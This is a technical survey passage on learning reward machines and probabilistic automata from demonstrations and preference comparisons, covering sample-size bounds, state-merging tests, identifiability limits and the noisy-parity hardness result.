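In the stacking task, 1,000 demonstrations left 24 solutions, 5,000 left four, and a million left only the two renamings of the true machine. With the forbidden configuration, four solutions remained after both 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Two of the four wrongly ignore the forbidden configuration after the first stack. Ruling them out would take a demonstration in which the robot passes through the forbidden configuration and then rebuilds the first stack, which rarely happens because the robot acts at random by then.

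A single negative example that is false can make the constraints unsatisfiable, so Shehab and colleagues use weighted MAX-SAT, which satisfies as many negative examples as possible instead of all of them. They tested it on a simulated robotic arm that touches three targets in order. Of 1,472 negative examples, 1.9% were false, and the ordinary solver found no solution. The MAX-SAT version found two machines up to renaming, the same two that remained after the researchers used the true machine to remove the false examples.

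The method was also applied to 200 recorded trajectories of thirsty mice in a maze. With two memory states allowed, it found one machine, in which a mouse first seeks water and then explores or goes home. This matches earlier descriptions of the mice, but the numerical fit is weak. The distance between the machine's policy and the observed one was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a uniformly random policy. A three-state machine did slightly worse than the two-state one, at 2.71.

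### When the labels are unknown too

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* removes the assumption that the observer knows the labels. The observer sees only environment states, such as grid cells, and has to infer both the memory updates and which cells share a label. Extra variables in the solver assign one label to each cell. The bound of |S|·u_max² still holds, by the same proof applied to sequences of cells.

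In the patrol task, histories of length 9 left 36 solutions, all renamings of one another. There are six ways to name the memory states and six to name the labels once the first cell's label is fixed. In a warehouse task, where a robot alternates between a pickup and a drop-off point and avoids a danger zone, 12 solutions remained, again all renamings. If every cell could have its own label, the solver could still fit the data, but each cell that the agent never enters in some memory state would add another transition that the data don't determine.

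Using all histories at length 9 in the patrol task produces about 414 million negative examples, which take up almost 25 GB. To avoid this, an active version of the method starts with short histories, collects machines that fit them, and looks for pairs of longer histories that some of these machines send to the same memory state and others send to different ones. The best pairs split the machines in half. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, the machines that send both to the same state are ruled out, but if it behaves the same, no machines are ruled out.

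With 250 queries at each length and 200 candidate machines, the active method reached the 36 patrol solutions in 96.6% of 30 trials by length 13, while random queries left 378 candidates on average. The active method needed about 292,000 negative examples and half the exhaustive method's computing time. In the warehouse task, when it used 100 candidates to choose its queries, it went from more than 150,000 candidates to the 12 solutions by length 12 in all 15 trials.

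### Moving to a new environment

Policy-equivalence is always relative to an environment, so two machines that agree in one environment may disagree in another. On the one-way loop, nothing reveals the effect of taking a second coffee while carrying the first. Suppose the agent then moves to a building where it can stay at the dispenser and take another cup at every step. The office is four steps away, an episode lasts 40 steps, and the agent takes its first cup at step 1. The best plan depends on how the learner filled in the blank row:

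| Reward for another cup | Next memory state | Best plan under the learned machine | Learned total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | carrying | five deliveries | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | empty-handed | five deliveries | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | carrying | take 36 cups, then deliver | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | carrying | take 40 cups, deliver none | 39 | 0 |

All four machines fit every comparison and all behaviour on the loop. The first is the true one, and the second is harmless here because the agent has no reason to take another cup. If another cup earns more than 1/8, the learned machine makes collecting cups better than delivering repeatedly. If it earns more than 1/4, the agent does better to skip even the final delivery.

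Filling every blank with a reward of 0 would avoid the problem in this example, but only because 0 is the true value. If the rater dislikes waste and gives −1 for each extra cup, an agent with a reward of 0 in that row has no reason to avoid extra cups and might take one whenever standing at the dispenser is convenient.

The rater can reveal the effect of a second cup before the move by judging a staged or simulated trajectory that the loop could never produce. Comparing cc with c gives the reward for the second cup. Comparing cco with cc then shows whether the agent still counts as carrying a coffee, since the visit to the office earns 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. An observer who relies on behaviour would have to watch an expert in the new building, because an expert on the loop can never take a second cup.

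## Memory states that are almost equivalent

A continuation can distinguish two memory states even if its rewards differ between them by only a millionth, provided the data are unlimited. With finite data, it also matters how large the difference is and how often trajectories in the data reach the two states.

Suppose a coffee goes cold if the agent idles while carrying it, and the rater gives 0.9 instead of 1 for delivering a cold coffee. "Carrying a fresh coffee" and "carrying a cold coffee" are then different memory states, whose rewards on the label o differ by 0.1. To test this, an observer can ask the rater to compare co with cno. If coffee never goes cold, both totals are 1 and the rater picks co with probability 0.5. If it can go cold, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.1) ≈ 0.525.

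With N answers, the share in favour of co has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/N) = 0.5/√N. The shift of 0.025 equals two standard errors when 1/√N = 0.025, so the observer needs about 1,600 answers on this exact pair.

The same calculation gives a general rule. Let g be the gap in total reward, and let p be the choice probability if there were no gap.

1. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so a small gap changes the choice probability by about p(1 − p)g.
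2. The standard error of the share is √(p(1 − p)/N).
3. Setting the change equal to k standard errors gives N = k²/(p(1 − p)g²).

For an evenly matched pair, detecting a gap of g at two standard errors takes 16/g² answers. Halving the gap quadruples that number, and a gap of 0.01 takes 160,000 answers. Lopsided pairs require more answers for the same gap. If the totals differ by 4, the rater already picks one side 98.2% of the time, and detecting an extra difference of 0.1 takes about 22,600 answers.

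Two standard errors is also a lenient requirement, because the test detects a real gap of that size only about half the time. Limiting false positives and false negatives to 5% each requires a gap of 3.29 standard errors, which takes about 4,300 answers for the coffee pair.

Analyzing the same answers differently would not help, because the answers are independent and their order adds no information beyond the share that favors each trajectory. Comparing a better pair of trajectories can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Ten fresh deliveries and ten cold ones differ by 1 in total reward, so the rater prefers the fresh ones with probability 0.731, and 19 answers are enough to distinguish this from an even split at two standard errors. The agent can repeat the small difference in reward because each delivery returns the memory to "empty-handed". This approach also relies on the rater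 adding up the rewards correctly over as many as 30 steps.

### Merging states from samples

An observer building a whole machine has many pairs of states to test. The best-developed theory of such testing concerns probabilistic deterministic automata, which generate strings at random. Each state has a probability for every next label and for stopping, and the current state and the label together determine the next state.

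Clark and Thollard (2004), in *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata*, call two states μ-distinguishable if the probability of generating some string differs by at least μ between them. The automaton's separation parameter is the largest μ for which every pair of states is μ-distinguishable. It is positive once equivalent states are merged, but it can be tiny.

Their algorithm needs a lower bound on μ, an upper bound on the number of states n, and an upper bound on the expected length of strings from any state. It builds a graph as follows:

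1. Start with one node for the start state, and store a sample of strings there.
2. Draw a fresh sample. For each node u and each label σ that has no arrow out of u yet, create a candidate node. Trace every string through the graph until it leaves at a candidate, and store the rest of the string there.
3. Make no decision about a candidate that has too few stored remainders. Call the minimum m0.
4. For every other candidate, compare the frequency of each remainder with its frequency at each existing node. If the largest difference from some node is at most μ/2, merge the candidate with that node by drawing the arrow to it. If every node differs by more, make the candidate a new node.
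5. Delete the undecided candidates and return to step 2. Stop when no candidate has enough remainders.
6. Send all missing arrows to a single "ground node", which stands for every rarely reached state.

The cutoff of μ/2 works if every estimated frequency is within μ/4 of its true value. Two samples from the same state then differ by less than μ/2, while samples from different states differ by more than μ/2, because their true difference is at least μ and the two errors together reduce it by less than μ/2.

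To make such errors unlikely, m0 must be at least (8/μ²) ln(96n|Σ|/(δ′μ)), where |Σ| is the number of labels and δ′ is a small share of the permitted failure probability. For ten states, three labels, μ = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the minimum is about 14,000 remainders per candidate. Estimating the label probabilities accurately can require more remainders.

Like the sampling version of REMAP, the algorithm has a PAC guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned distribution over strings is within ε of the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the amount of data needed is polynomial in the parameters. The guarantee covers the predictions but only part of the machine. The graph contains every state that the automaton visits often enough, while the ground node may replace the others. The guarantee also depends on the bound μ that the user supplies. With μ = 0.2, the algorithm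 will merge states that differ by only 0.05.

The same argument works for rewards estimated from logistic comparisons. Let g be the smallest difference in total reward between any two inequivalent memory states, measured on the continuation that best distinguishes them. Suppose the observer tests all continuations up to the length bound and estimates each reward total with error less than g/4. Merging two states whenever their estimated totals differ by less than g/2 on every continuation then merges exactly the equivalent states.

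### Regular decision processes

In a regular decision process, a hidden automaton reads the history, and its state determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The next observation can therefore depend on the hidden memory, whereas in a reward machine only the reward does.

Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, let an agent act at random and treat its records as strings generated by a probabilistic automaton. If the number of states has a known limit, the part of their bound that comes from telling states apart grows as 1/(ρημ²), where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of reaching a state within n steps and η is the smallest nonzero probability of an observation.

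In their example, an agent crosses a grid with two rows, and an enemy guards each column. Each enemy is in the top cell with one of two probabilities, which swap whenever the agent hits an enemy. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6 in every column, μ is 0.05, half their difference, because the agent chooses each row half the time. If they are instead 0.5 and 0.51, μ falls to 0.005, and 1/μ² rises from 400 to 40,000.

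Learning from existing records is harder because the learner can't collect more. Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, describe a merge test for this case whose cutoff depends on the sample size. The algorithm, AdaCT-H, keeps two states apart only if some beginning of a remainder differs in frequency by at least

√(2 ln(8K/δ)/m),

where m is the size of the smaller sample and K grows exponentially with the number of steps left. With enough data, it returns the exact minimal automaton with probability at least 1 − 4AOQδ, for A actions, O observations and Q states.

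With two actions, two observations, two reward values, ten states and five steps left, an overall confidence of 95% gives a cutoff of about √(41.1/m), where m is the number of remainders for each state. With 41 remainders or fewer, the cutoff is above 1, so the algorithm merges the states whatever the data contain. The cutoff falls to 0.1 at about 4,100 remainders. Deb and colleagues give the required dataset size as proportional to 1/μ, but the cutoff falls below μ only when each state has on the order of 1/μ² remainders, so 1/μ² is the safer figure.

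The separation parameter also depends on what the test compares. In a T-maze, the first observation tells the agent whether to turn up or down at the end of a long corridor. Halfway along, an agent that moves at random rarely follows a particular path that reveals the difference, and Deb and colleagues put μ at 0.5^6, or about 0.016. They suggest comparing the probabilities of patterns instead, such as the probability that a certain observation ever occurs again. In long episodes, this probability is 0 from one state and close to 1 from the other.

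Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2025) prove in *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* that the older parameter can shrink like 2^−H for episodes of length H. Using patterns can exponentially reduce the amount of data required. However, at least one pattern must reveal the memory, so part of the problem becomes choosing the patterns.

### Small singular values

For hidden Markov models, the analogue of the separation parameter is the smallest singular value of the model's matrices. This is the smallest factor by which a matrix can multiply the length of a vector, and it is 0 exactly when the matrix fails the rank condition. Sharan and colleagues use a version that measures length by the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries.

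The rater reacts with probability 0.9 when attentive and 0.4 when distracted, and stays in the same state with probability s. The singular values of the transition matrix are 1 and |2s − 1|. The smaller one is 0.6 for s = 0.8 and 0 for s = 0.5, where the memory cannot be detected from the signals. For s = 0.51 it is 0.02, so the model is only barely identifiable.

The memory can be detected from the covariance of two consecutive signals. Each state's reaction probability differs from the average of 0.65 by 0.25, so the covariance is 0.25² × (2s − 1). Without memory, the covariance would be 0, and its estimate from N independent pairs of signals would have a standard error of 0.2275/√N. Detecting the memory at two standard errors therefore takes about 147 pairs for s = 0.8 and 132,000 for s = 0.51.

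Similar reaction probabilities raise the number of pairs needed even more, because the covariance is proportional to the square of their difference. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 instead of 0.9 and 0.4, the difference is a fifth as large and the observer needs 5^4 = 625 times as many pairs, or about 92,000 for s = 0.8.

### Memory states that are hard to reach

Two memory states can differ greatly and still be hard to tell apart if the data rarely reach one of them. Suppose the agent can produce ten labels, and a five-label code leads to a memory state in which every further label earns a reward of 1. All other labels earn 0. This is a version of the combination lock that Kausik and colleagues use. A random sequence starts with the code with probability 1/10^5. After 100,000 random sequences, the chance of never having opened the lock is still 37%, and it takes about 300,000 to reduce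 this to 5%.

Once the lock is open, detecting a gap of 1 takes about 19 comparisons, but getting that many from random sequences takes about 1.9 million tries. If random data reach a state with probability ρ, the rule for the number of comparisons needed to detect a small gap g becomes 16/(ρg²).

In *A Lower Bound for Learning Distributions Generated by Probabilistic Automata*, Balle, Castro and Gavaldà use a merge test that estimates the distance between two states to within α, but returns "?" if the data reach either state with probability below β. The test needs at most about 3/(α²β) samples, times a logarithmic factor, unless β is much smaller than α². For α = 0.05, β = 0.01 and a 5% chance of error, that is about 1.9 million samples.

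An observer who already has two specific machines in mind can avoid the wait by choosing the sequences. Murjani and Patel give an algorithm that finds a shortest experiment to separate two candidates. In a corridor where that experiment takes eight steps, 25 designed trajectories favoured the true model by about 10^15 to 1, compared with typical odds of only about 2.5 to 1 for 25 random trajectories.

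If the code is unknown, there are 100,000 candidate machines, and each failed attempt rules out only one. Choosing one label at a time by its expected information doesn't help, because no first label reveals anything by itself. Murjani and Patel found this in all four of their test environments. In one, the agent had to take two different actions in a particular order, and choosing one label at a time never found that sequence.

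### The noisy-parity obstacle

Sometimes the data contain enough information, but no known method can extract it in a reasonable time. Suppose each trajectory consists of 50 labels, each 0 or 1. At the end, the rater gives 1 if a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of 1s, and −1 if it contains an even number. A reward machine with about 100 memory states can represent this by tracking the position and whether the number of 1s so far in the subset is odd.

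A rater who compares such a trajectory with the empty sequence prefers the trajectory with probability 0.731 when the count is odd and 0.269 when it is even. Each answer therefore indicates whether the count is odd, with a 26.9% chance of error. Finding the subset from random trajectories is the noisy-parity problem.

About 1,500 random comparisons are enough to identify the subset, because the correct subset matches 73.1% of the answers on average and any other subset matches only half. But an exhaustive search would have to check 2^50 subsets, or about 10^15. Without noise, the observer could find the subset by solving a system of linear equations. With noise, all known methods take more than polynomial time, according to Balle and colleagues.

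Merging states doesn't get around this. The "odd" and "even" states differ by 2 in reward, and random data reach both easily. But the difference appears only at the end, and near the start each complete continuation has a probability of about 2^−49, so the data will almost never contain the same continuation from both states. Balle and colleagues prove that methods based on tests like theirs need more than (1/μ)^c queries for every c below 1. Their hard cases are noiseless parities, so the limit applies to this family of methods, not to all algorithms.

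The broader hardness result depends on a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography that no polynomial-time algorithm learns parities from uniformly random inputs whose answers are flipped at a fixed rate below one half. Clark and Thollard credit Kearns and colleagues (1994) with showing that an efficient learner for all probabilistic deterministic automata would also solve this noisy parity problem. Ronca and De Giacomo use the same argument to show that, under the same assumption, the running time for regular decision processes must depend on μ.

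The assumption doesn't apply if the observer can choose the trajectories. A trajectory with a single 1 has an odd count exactly when the position of that 1 is in the subset. An observer who asks about each of the 50 positions 41 times and takes the majority answer for each one finds the whole subset with about 95% probability, using 2,050 answers.

The result also concerns the hardest machines, and typical ones may be easier. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method for automata drawn at random. It describes states by approximate signatures and works even when different states share a signature.

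### What a merge means

If a fitted machine keeps two states apart, the observer can point to a continuation on which they differ. A merge is harder to interpret, because the states may be equivalent or there may have been too little data to separate them. To distinguish these explanations, the observer needs to know how large a gap the test could have missed. If the rater splits evenly between co and cno, 100 answers rule out gaps above about 0.4 at two standard errors, 1,600 rule out gaps above 0.1, and 160,000 rule out gaps above 0.01. These bounds don't cover continuations the observer never tested.

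Algorithms handle missing evidence differently. AdaCT-H merges two states unless it finds a difference between them, while Clark and Thollard's algorithm postpones the decision and eventually uses the ground node. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) notes that when the available inputs are restricted, most states remain indistinguishable and naive merging is unreliable. Its algorithm scores each possible merge by how many states the merge would remove while keeping the machine deterministic, and carries out the highest-scoring merge first. A high score means that many observed transitions are consistent with the merge, which is stronger evidence than the absence of a contradiction, but unseen transitions could still differ.

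More data may not resolve the ambiguity. Murjani and Patel calculated the separation parameter for the policies that collected the data in their four environments. In three of them it was exactly 0, so no amount of data from the same policy could have separated the states. Changing the policy made the parameter positive in all three.

The number of states in a fitted machine does not reliably show whether it has captured the memory. In tests by Deb and colleagues, three methods learned automata with 220, 116 and 91 states for the same task, and all three led to an optimal policy. In the T-maze, a heuristic method learned an automaton with 29 states and its policy received no reward, while the pattern-based method learned one with 18 states and its policy received an average reward of 4.

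The harm from a mistaken merge depends on what the agent does next. Merging fresh and cold coffee misjudges the reward for each delivery by at most 0.1. Merging the open and closed states of the combination lock barely affects predictions for random sequences, which rarely open the lock, but an agent that knew the code would open it every time. Deb and colleagues measure this difference in behavior with a concentrability coefficient, which compares how often the optimal policy makes each transition with how often the data-collecting policy does, and takes the largest ratio. For the lock it is at least 100,000, so a machine can predict the recorded data almost perfectly and still miss the open state, the only one that matters to the agent.
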